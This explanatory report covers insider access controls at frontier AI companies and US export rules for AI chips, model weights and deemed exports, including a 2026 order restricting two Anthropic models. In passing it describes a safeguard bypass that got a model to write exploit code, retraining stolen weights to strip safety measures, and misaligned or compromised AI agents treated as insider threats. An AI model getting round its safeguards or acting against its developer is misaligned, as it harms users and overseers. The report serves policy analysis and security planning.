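# Controlling access to frontier AI models and chips inside organisations, beyond export rules

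## What is being protected, and from whom inside an organisation?

Internal access controls at an AI company are the rules and technical measures that determine which employees, contractors and partners can reach its models, research secrets and computing power. They matter most at the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. An insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems or premises, from a temporary contractor to the chief scientist. The term does not imply wrongdoing.

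Governments control some of the same things from outside the organisation through export controls. These legal rules forbid sending certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or people, or allow it only with a government licence. The main American rules for items with both civilian and military uses are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. Sytsma (2026) judges in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that such controls can delay the technology's spread but may not contain it permanently.

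Inside a company, four things are worth controlling: model weights, algorithmic insights, chips and computing time, and the use of unreleased models. Security engineers usually divide the aim of protection into confidentiality (no outsider obtains a copy), integrity (nobody tampers) and availability (the system keeps working). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a cross-industry task force, applies all three to a developer's models, its research and software, and the data that go into and come out of its systems. These aims suit theft and sabotage better than misuse, because an employee who asks an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack has not copied or altered anything.

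### Model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever holds a copy can run and alter the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American policy research organisation RAND, focuses on weights because they condense the computing power, data and methods used in training. A rival would have to assemble all of these again to reproduce the weights, whereas a thief with the file needs only chips to run it on and the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into, which it may be possible to work out from the weights. RAND's figures, now dated, put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at a reported $78 million to train, while running a model cost under half a cent per 750 words or so.

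Someone who steals a model also escapes the developer's supervision. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that the thief can retrain the stolen copy to remove its safety measures, and then use it for AI research or large-scale misuse. An insider who can change the weights can do harm without stealing them, by altering the model's behaviour or corrupting the data and code that will train its successor. Such changes may compound from one model to the next, and Delaney and colleagues expect them to be hard to detect.

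Model weights are easier to guard than most secrets for two reasons. First, the files are large. Frontier models already ran to terabytes in 2024, so moving a copy takes time and creates traffic that a monitoring team can notice. Second, few of the people who use a model need direct access to its weights, because they can send requests through an interface that returns only the model's answers. A company can therefore keep the weights on a small number of guarded servers and off laptops.

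### Algorithmic insights

Algorithmic insights are unpublished methods and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. They include ways to design and train a model, improve it cheaply after the main training, and run it faster. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), illustrates their value with the finding that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months.

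Stolen weights give the thief one working model, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief later trains. The RAND researchers give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had obtained it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have made each of their later language models more useful. A training method is of little use without chips, data and engineers, so a lone employee who memorises one may only be able to sell it or take it to a better-equipped organisation.

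Better methods helped the Chinese company DeepSeek make up for missing hardware, but it also had a great many chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite its V3 and R1 models, which competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks with roughly a tenth of the computing power and budget. That comparison needs care because the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for V3 covered only the final training run, not earlier research. Analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

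A company cannot lock its insights in one place as it can its weights. The same idea may be in code on a developer's machine, a design document, a chat thread, a slide for executives and several people's heads, and researchers need it there to do their work. An insight can also be valuable without being large or complex. Experts at RAND's workshop said that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A training system of tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to reproduce from memory. Some insights lose their value within weeks because other laboratories find them independently, while others give an advantage for years.

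A person who can examine a model's weights may work out some of the methods that produced them, so a company that wants to protect its research secrets has to protect its weights as well.

### Chips and computing time

AI chips are the specialised processors that train and run models. Developers link thousands of them into clusters and divide the computing time among research teams. RAND's researchers treat this computing power mainly as something a thief needs rather than as a target for theft, and research on insiders covers it less than weights or insights.

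Computing power is what a person with stolen training methods or a stolen model most often lacks. An employee who can start jobs on a company cluster could train a private model or run a copied one there without removing any hardware from the building. The same permissions allow sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or tying up machines that others need.

Software can hold these permissions too. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies may let their internal AI systems read private code, write experimental code and launch training runs, none of which a public chatbot can do. Controlling computing time therefore partly means deciding which programs may use it, and on whose behalf.

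### Unreleased models

An unreleased model is one that its developer uses internally but has not opened to the public. Researchers define internal deployment differently. Kwon and Casper define it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that definition as too narrow, because staff also use publicly available models for sensitive internal work. It uses "unreleased" for models that only, or almost only, their developer can access.

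Unreleased models are often ahead of anything the public can use. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking ability, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that both companies still had models far more powerful than those they had released. Mills relied on unnamed sources for the comparison, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years.

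Unreleased models may also refuse fewer requests. Developers make "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, so that researchers can measure what a model can do without its safeguards. An insider with bad intentions may find access to one of these more useful than a copy of the weights, because they wouldn't need to steal anything or find chips to run it on. Delaney and colleagues list help with biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks among the possible uses. The insider gains less if public models can do nearly as much, and Delaney and colleagues accept that a developer whose internal model adds almost nothing to public models has a stronger case that it is safe.

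### The kinds of insider

A familiar insider threat is an employee who steals for a rival or a state. Some take the job in order to steal, while others are recruited later through bribery, blackmail or seduction. Delaney and colleagues add personal grievance and misguided ideology to the motives for insider wrongdoing, so a company cannot look only for employees working for outsiders.

An insider with an undisclosed outside affiliation is harder to classify. An outside affiliation is a tie to another employer, company, government or recruitment programme that could divide an insider's loyalty. Someone who hides one may not have taken anything and may never do so, but the company cannot assess a conflict of interest it does not know about, and the other party may later ask for a favour.

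Careless employees intend no harm, but they may describe a result too fully at a conference, discuss work with a friend at another laboratory, or be tricked by a message into revealing a password. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human sources, including staff who disclose information by accident, as the most serious threat to algorithmic insights. Carelessness also lowers the skill an outside attacker needs. The same experts judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

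Authorised users can also misuse a model or a cluster. Kwon and Casper describe an employee who redirects an internal AI system towards harmful goals by changing its instructions, and they point out that a badly written prompt can do the same by mistake. Checking who has logged in will not catch either case, because the user has permission to be in the system.

Senior people pose a different problem because they can override the rules. Requiring a second person's approval does little to stop an executive who can appoint that person, grant an exception or order logging to be turned off. RAND gives a senior member of the research team as its example of a dangerous insider, but its concern in that example is how much the person can access. Authority over the controls is an additional power, and a company's own security staff may be unable to check it.

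The newest case is the AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own with an employee's permissions. Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned or compromised models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend, or that an attacker has subverted) a distinct form of insider threat. Delaney and colleagues treat "autonomous AI misbehavior" separately from human insiders. Under either classification, a company has to vet models differently from people. It can interview a job applicant and call former employers, but for a model it has to rely on tests, such as staged chances to misbehave. Even an agent without bad aims can cause a leak. For example, a coding assistant with broad access to a company's code may show a user material that the user has no permission to see.

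### RAND's scale of attackers and security levels

How strong the defences should be depends on whom they have to stop. In 2024, RAND introduced a scale with five classes of attacker, called operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5), and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). The budgets below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

| Attacker class | People, time and money | Matching security level |
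|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited skill, several days, $1,000 | SL1 can likely stop them |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One capable hacker, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 can likely stop most of them |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | SL3 can likely stop them |
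| OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 can likely stop most of them |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, $1 billion, plus state resources | SL5 could plausibly stop most of them |

Insiders first appear in the third class of the scale. RAND states that SL2 does not cover them, although they are "one of the biggest risks for a system at this level". It groups them with criminal gangs because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

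An employee who works with a foreign intelligence service is harder to defend against than one acting alone, and combines the access of OC3 with the resources of OC4 or OC5. In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues wrote that even leading developers admit they cannot yet defend against such people, citing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

The scale is a planning tool rather than a measurement. RAND looked for real examples of each attack method, but it matched defences to attackers largely on the judgement of experts, 32 of whom it interviewed for the 2024 study. The experts agreed more about what weaker attackers can do than about what states can do, so the upper levels are less certain.

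In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights after consulting 20 experts. They kept the same attacker classes but added measures at each level to protect knowledge that moves between people. A company can choose different levels for weights and insights. The RAND researchers describe a hypothetical company that aims for level 4 on weights but stays at level 2 on insights, because it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights. That company could hardly claim to be able to stop a determined employee from leaving with its research secrets.

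## Which AI chips and model weights do export controls cover?

As of December 2026, US export controls cover AI chips above certain performance thresholds, but no entry on the Commerce Control List covers model weights. The list is the core of the EAR and gives each kind of controlled item an entry number. An item without its own entry can still need a licence if BIS restricts the destination, recipient or intended use.

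### How BIS scores a chip

Entry 3A090 covers AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them, so an exporter cannot avoid the rules by shipping a finished server. Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology or software, which matters because factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, including those that American companies design.

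The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, covered chips based on both their processing speed and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower connections, which it could sell in China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed that option with two simpler paragraphs, 3A090.a and 3A090.b, which don't depend on connection speed.

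Both paragraphs rely on a score called total processing performance (TPP). It is the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations, meaning the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. The formal definition is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so the formula counts it as two. Data sheets usually do the same, so a reader can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length without doubling it again. The exporter must use whichever bit length gives the highest TPP. Data sheets often quote a "sparse" speed, which assumes the chip can skip half the numbers, but TPP uses the lower "dense" speed.

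Multiplying by bit length puts calculations at different bit lengths on one scale. A typical AI chip works about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so its score stays about the same.

BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could split one powerful processor into several small chips, each below the TPP limit, and a buyer could join them up again. The thresholds are:

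- **3A090.a:** a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
- **3A090.b:** a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Neither paragraph covers chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their maker did not design or market them for data centres. This excludes many gaming graphics cards from the controls in both paragraphs.

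### A worked example: the H100 and the H20

Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 989.5 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. At 8 bits it performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second, which gives the same score. *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by the data-centre contractor Introl, gives the same figure for the later H200, which has the same processing speed as the H100 but more memory.

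Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. It performs 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. That is about half the main threshold and 32 points below the 2,400 at which the first test in 3A090.b begins. Its area is roughly 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the second test begins. The H20 therefore falls outside both paragraphs.

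| Chip | Approximate TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within 3A090.a? | Below both limits for case-by-case review for China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No | Yes, but 3A090 does not cover it |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,800 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Yes | No |

The H20 also shows a weakness of the TPP score, which measures arithmetic but not memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its own memory. Bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model, and the H20 has more of it than the H100. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, even though the chip was below the thresholds. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a particular company for particular products by sending it an "is informed"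 letter. HSF Kramer (2026), an international law firm, reports that BIS is using these letters more often. BIS can therefore add to a company's obligations without changing the list.

### Which sales need a licence?

Exporters need a licence to send a chip above the thresholds to China or to a wider group of countries that raise security concerns for the United States. They also need one to sell such a chip anywhere in the world to a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China (including Hong Kong), Russia or Iran.

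Since 19 November 2026, exporters have also needed a licence to ship chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim rule behind this change, cites a high risk of diversion, in which a buyer passes chips on to someone the rules bar, sometimes with help from company insiders. Exporters do not need this licence to supply sites in the five countries that belong to companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, if they report the shipments.

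For several years BIS reviewed applications to send these chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it expected to refuse them. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, according to a legal note on JD Supra. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100 meets both limits, but exporters still need a licence for it because its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold at which control begins.

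An exporter must meet several conditions to get case-by-case review. It must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers for use in the United States. This appears to rule out a controlled chip made only for China, because its limit would be zero. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must also test samples there before export.

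Other conditions of sale concern access inside the buyer's organisation. The application must describe the buyer's physical security and its checks on customers, and the buyer must prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users located in China, Russia, Iran and five other places, or owned by companies based there. BIS requires internal access controls only of the foreign buyer.

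The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments to China from other countries and for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. A Chinese company might therefore get a licence for H200s in Shanghai more easily than for the same chips in Dubai.

### Renting chips remotely

A company barred from buying a chip may be able to rent time on one in another country. For years the EAR largely allowed this. BIS concluded in a 2009 advisory opinion that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to the regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, explains the reasoning. The customer receives no hardware, and BIS had also found that letting foreigners use software on an American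 server was not an export if they could not download the software or receive controlled technology.

In May 2025, however, BIS warned that supplying chips or support for training a model could need a licence if the supplier knew the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning generally did not cover a Chinese company training an ordinary commercial model on rented chips in Malaysia.

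The November 2026 rule narrows this gap by requiring a licence for the chips rather than for the rental. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country, or to their foreign subsidiaries. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

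The rule counts access as significant above a combined TPP of 12,000,000. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that operators must add up the access they provide across data centres that share work through a network. The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100 chips, each with a TPP of 15,832, or about 333 of the newer B200s. Frontier developers use clusters of tens of thousands of chips, so the rule also covers access well below the scale of frontier training.

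If a data centre starts giving Chinese customers access above the threshold after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that provided such access before the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements open to challenge. The rule does not cover commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on a social network or products in an online shop. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security.

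The rule applies only when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it still appears not to cover remote access to chips that have never left the United States. An American data centre may therefore not need a licence under this provision to rent out such chips, even to a Chinese customer. BIS's stated concern is with overseas data centres, and the Wiley note concludes that the rule narrows the old position on cloud computing without overturning it.

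The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to an item directly, as it controls exports, without relying on a shipment of chips. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. BIS's November rule achieves part of the same aim through its existing power over exports. The interim rule is already in force but open to public comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still revise details such as the threshold.

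### Companies half-owned by listed firms

BIS also restricts sales to the companies, research institutes and people on its Entity List, which it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Sellers need a licence to supply many of them with almost anything the EAR cover. Traditionally, an unlisted subsidiary did not automatically face the same restrictions as its listed parent. A listed company could therefore buy through a subsidiary with a different name, although exporters were supposed to treat the ownership as a warning sign.

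In September 2025 BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule, often called the 50 per cent rule, to close this gap. It extends the restrictions to any company in which one or more listed firms together own at least half, directly or through other companies. If two listed firms each hold 25 per cent of a third company, the rule covers that company. Exporters therefore have to check a customer's name and trace its owners.

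The rule is not in force. BIS suspended it for one year in November 2025, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the two countries. The rule will return in January 2027 unless BIS acts again.

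The suspension matters less for advanced AI chips than for other goods, because the chip rules have their own ownership test. A company whose ultimate parent is in China needs a licence for those chips whether or not its parent is on a list. The suspended rule would make more difference for items that no list entry covers, including model weights.

China made a similar concession at almost the same time. In April 2025 it had put 16 American organisations on its export control list and banned exports to them of items with both civilian and military uses. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported a further two-month suspension of the ban from 10 November in *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Exporters can apply for licences to supply these organisations in the meantime. Both governments restrict named organisations as well as types of goods, and both have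 used some of those restrictions to bargain in trade talks.

### Model weights and entry 4E091

The United States came close to controlling model weights as a category. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It created entry 4E091 for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Reaching that total would take 10,000 H100 chips nearly ten months at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed, or about 4 × 10^14 operations per second each.

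The rule would have required a licence to export such weights to any country, with an exception for companies based in the United States and certain allies. It also covered some weights produced abroad with American chips. It excluded published weights, and it excluded closed models less powerful than the best published one because a buyer could download the better model instead.

Most of the requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The announcement did not change the text of the regulations, and the entry for weights remained there for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear during this period which parts of the rule still applied.

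On 19 November 2026, BIS formally removed entry 4E091, which covered model weights, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips. The rule also removed the worldwide licence requirement for chips, so whether an export needs a licence again depends on the destination country. Some parts of the AI Diffusion Rule survived, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the rule on foreign-made chips. None of the surviving parts that Morrison Foerster identifies restores a list entry for weights.

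### What still applies to unlisted weights

Closed weights without a list entry most naturally fall under EAR99, the label for items that the regulations cover but the control list does not name. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most countries without a licence. An American company could normally copy such weights to its own servers in London, and the export rules would not specify how to protect them there.

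Unlisted items can still need a licence because of their destination, recipient or purpose. The embargoes on countries such as Cuba and North Korea cover them, and so do most Entity List restrictions. Other rules apply when an exporter knows that an item will help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, with certain missiles, or with military intelligence in China, Russia and some other countries. A company that knowingly sent its weights to a Chinese military intelligence agency would need a licence, even if it had used little computing power to train the model.

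These end-use rules are harder to apply than a list entry because they depend on what the exporter knows. A company can classify a model against a training-compute threshold before anyone asks for a copy, but to apply an end-use rule it must find out who the recipient is and what they plan to do, and the recipient may lie. The same model can write hospital software and help plan a cyberattack, so the stated purpose of a transfer is weaker evidence of how the model will be used than it would be for a specialised machine part.

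Published weights are not subject to the EAR. The regulations generally exclude technology and software that anyone can obtain and freely pass on, for example from a public website. An ordinary download therefore needs no licence, even in a country to which the developer could not have sent an unpublished copy. Sharing weights privately with a few approved laboratories does not count as publication, because the public cannot get them.

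The exclusion has a practical basis as well as a legal one. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Requiring a licence after that would burden people who obey the law while copies continued to spread. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if governments apply them at the right points. Chips are one such point, because free and stolen copies alike need hardware to run on. The exclusion also means that a company can choose to put its model beyond the export rules by publishing the weights, generally without needing permission.

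A company may still need a licence to share a closed model that is not on the control list. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company at short notice, as it did with Nvidia's H20. In June 2026 the Commerce Department did the same with two Anthropic models, requiring a licence for access by any foreign person, including those inside the United States. It lifted the order 18 days later. HSF Kramer describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models.

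## When does an employee's access to a model count as an export?

When a company in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the EAR treat the release as an export to that person's country, even if the person never leaves the office. Lawyers call this a deemed export. The rule plainly covers an engineer who reads controlled source code. It is much less clear whether it covers an engineer who only types questions into a model, but the Commerce Department assumed that it does in an order it sent to Anthropic in June 2026.

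### How the deemed-export rule works

"Technology" in the EAR means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, such as a design or a manufacturing method. Under BIS's rules, a company releases technology or source code when a foreign person inspects something that reveals it or receives it in speech or writing, so a conversation at a desk can be an export. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs but people cannot easily read.

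A release has to reveal something. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, cites BIS's 2016 explanation of why "potential access" is not enough. An engineer who has permission to open a controlled file but never opens it has received nothing. The same is true of someone who holds a properly encrypted file without the key. If a company hands over the key knowing that a release will follow, it needs the same kind of authorisation as for the file.

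A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. Birthplace does not matter. The rule covers a British researcher on a temporary work visa but not a researcher born in China who holds a green card.

The EAR treat a release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for military items, are stricter. They count every country where the person has ever been a citizen or is now a permanent resident, according to Boston College's compliance guide, *Key Definitions*.

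| Employee in the United States | Country under the EAR | Countries under the ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a temporary work visa | China | China |
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | None, because the rule does not apply | None |
| Indian citizen with permanent residency in the UK | UK | India and UK |
| Indian citizen who later also became a British citizen | UK | India and UK |

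According to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, a company needs a licence if it intends to release controlled technology to a foreign person and would need a licence to send the same technology to that person's country. A company may therefore need a licence to show a design to a Chinese engineer but not to a Canadian one. Technology that isn't on the control list usually needs no licence for either.

An employee's ties to another organisation can affect whether the company needs a licence. BIS gives the example of an Indian employee of an American company who is on sabbatical from an Indian organisation on the Entity List. The company needs a licence to share any technology covered by the EAR with that employee, even technology it could normally send to India without one, because BIS treats a release to a current employee of a listed organisation as a release to the organisation. If the employee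 has left the listed organisation, only the ordinary rule applies. A company could break the rules because it does not know about an employee's other job.

Each licence application covers one person. BIS's *Deemed Exports Licensing Guidelines Foreign Persons* require a passport, a CV, a letter of explanation and a technology control plan, which sets out who in the organisation may access controlled technology. The employer must keep the person away from the controlled work until BIS decides. Upadhyay (2026) adds in *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk* that companies sponsoring an H-1B work visa must certify whether the job needs such a licence. Fines can exceed $374,000 per violation, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

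The rule also applies to American technology abroad. If a company's London office shows controlled source code to a Chinese citizen, that counts as a "deemed reexport" to China, unless an exception applies.

These rules have a limited effect on AI developers because no list entry covers model weights. A foreign-person engineer who opens an unpublished weights file has probably received "technology" under these rules, but the company would not ordinarily need a licence. It may need one to show the same engineer a controlled chip design, and perhaps to share some of the model's output.

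### When a model's answer is controlled technology

Khawam and Schnabel, of the Law Reform Institute, argue in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that a model's answers can be controlled technology. A working design for a missile guidance system would help a foreign military as much if it came from a chatbot as from a stolen blueprint. Both the EAR and the ITAR define controlled information by its content, regardless of who or what produced it, so an answer can need a licence even if the model doesn't.

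The institute tested whether public models can produce such answers, working with an expert who had analysed for the State Department which items the ITAR cover. The testers asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of military equipment and did not try to get round the safeguards. In at least one category, every model gave information that the ITAR would probably control. The test shows that this can happen but not how often. Nobody built anything from the answers to see whether they were right. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the institute kept the categories secret to avoid helping others evade the rules.

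Khawam and Schnabel accept that many answers from a model trained on public text only repeat published information, which is outside the rules. But a model can also combine scattered facts into a design that nobody has published, and a private reply to one user is not publication. Khawam and Schnabel think the law would treat the company that runs the model as the exporter, because it decides who gets access. Civil liability does not depend on intent, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model.

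The argument is strongest for a company's own staff. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a later Just Security article, applies it to staff who test whether unreleased models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These testers deliberately seek the kind of detail that export rules control, from a model that may have few safeguards. If the tester is a foreign person and the model supplies that detail, the company may have made a deemed export. The company also knows far more about a tester's nationality than about a customer's.

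Even so, the argument covers particular answers, not access to the model. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that answers the model has not yet given are at most "potential access". The information must also be necessary for a specific controlled item, so a general lesson in virology would not count, and a design that doesn't work probably wouldn't either. Khawam and Schnabel acknowledge that neither BIS nor the State Department has issued authoritative guidance on the question.

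Complying would be difficult because nobody knows a model's answer in advance, and an expert can take hours to classify a single one. The ITAR make compliance harder because the State Department has a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals. The Just Security article suggests keeping some employees out of tests designed to draw out weapons information, while letting them use the model for other work. This restriction would be far narrower than the one the government imposed in June 2026.

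### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Rozenshtein (2026) reports both Sacks's account and Anthropic's in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

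At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. BIS uses the same tool to restrict individual companies' chip sales. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a repost of Bloomberg's report. It expressly included deemed exports, so it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

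Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night, including its foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Sacks was more specific in public, saying the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

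Anthropic disputed this the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. In the demonstration the company had reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a new model if a narrow bypass were enough to force a recall, because every safeguard in the industry has some weakness. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

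Anthropic later tested the most serious finding in the Amazon report, in which Fable 5 had written code to exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models it tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, restricting Fable 5 could not have kept this ability from China.

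A second letter followed on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick now judged the safeguards against diversion to be adequate for some users of Mythos 5. The letter removed the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. For the next four days, Anthropic's foreign staff could therefore use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, without a licence, but still needed one for Fable 5. Even if the government trusted a short list of organisations more than the general public, that would not explain why it restricted the same employees' access to Fable 5.

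Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter for requests that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

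### Did using the model count as an export?

Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, dangerous answers, or any use of the running model. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. Ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with the files. The case for controlling dangerous answers is arguable, for the reasons Khawam and Schnabel give. Controlling all use is the hardest to defend, because BIS had long treated remote use of software as a service rather than an export.

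*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, treats the pending Remote Access Security Act as a sign that Congress thinks BIS needs new powers to control such use. The letter relied on two existing powers, one to impose interim controls on emerging technologies and one to require licences where an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern, but it knows of no precedent for using these powers against every foreign person in the world.

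The government's best answer may be distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the replies. This can transfer some of the model's abilities without anyone seeing the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. That comparison is persuasive for an employee who asks a model for help with a spreadsheet, but less so for a rival company that sends millions of questions. The June letter, however, did not distinguish between the two.

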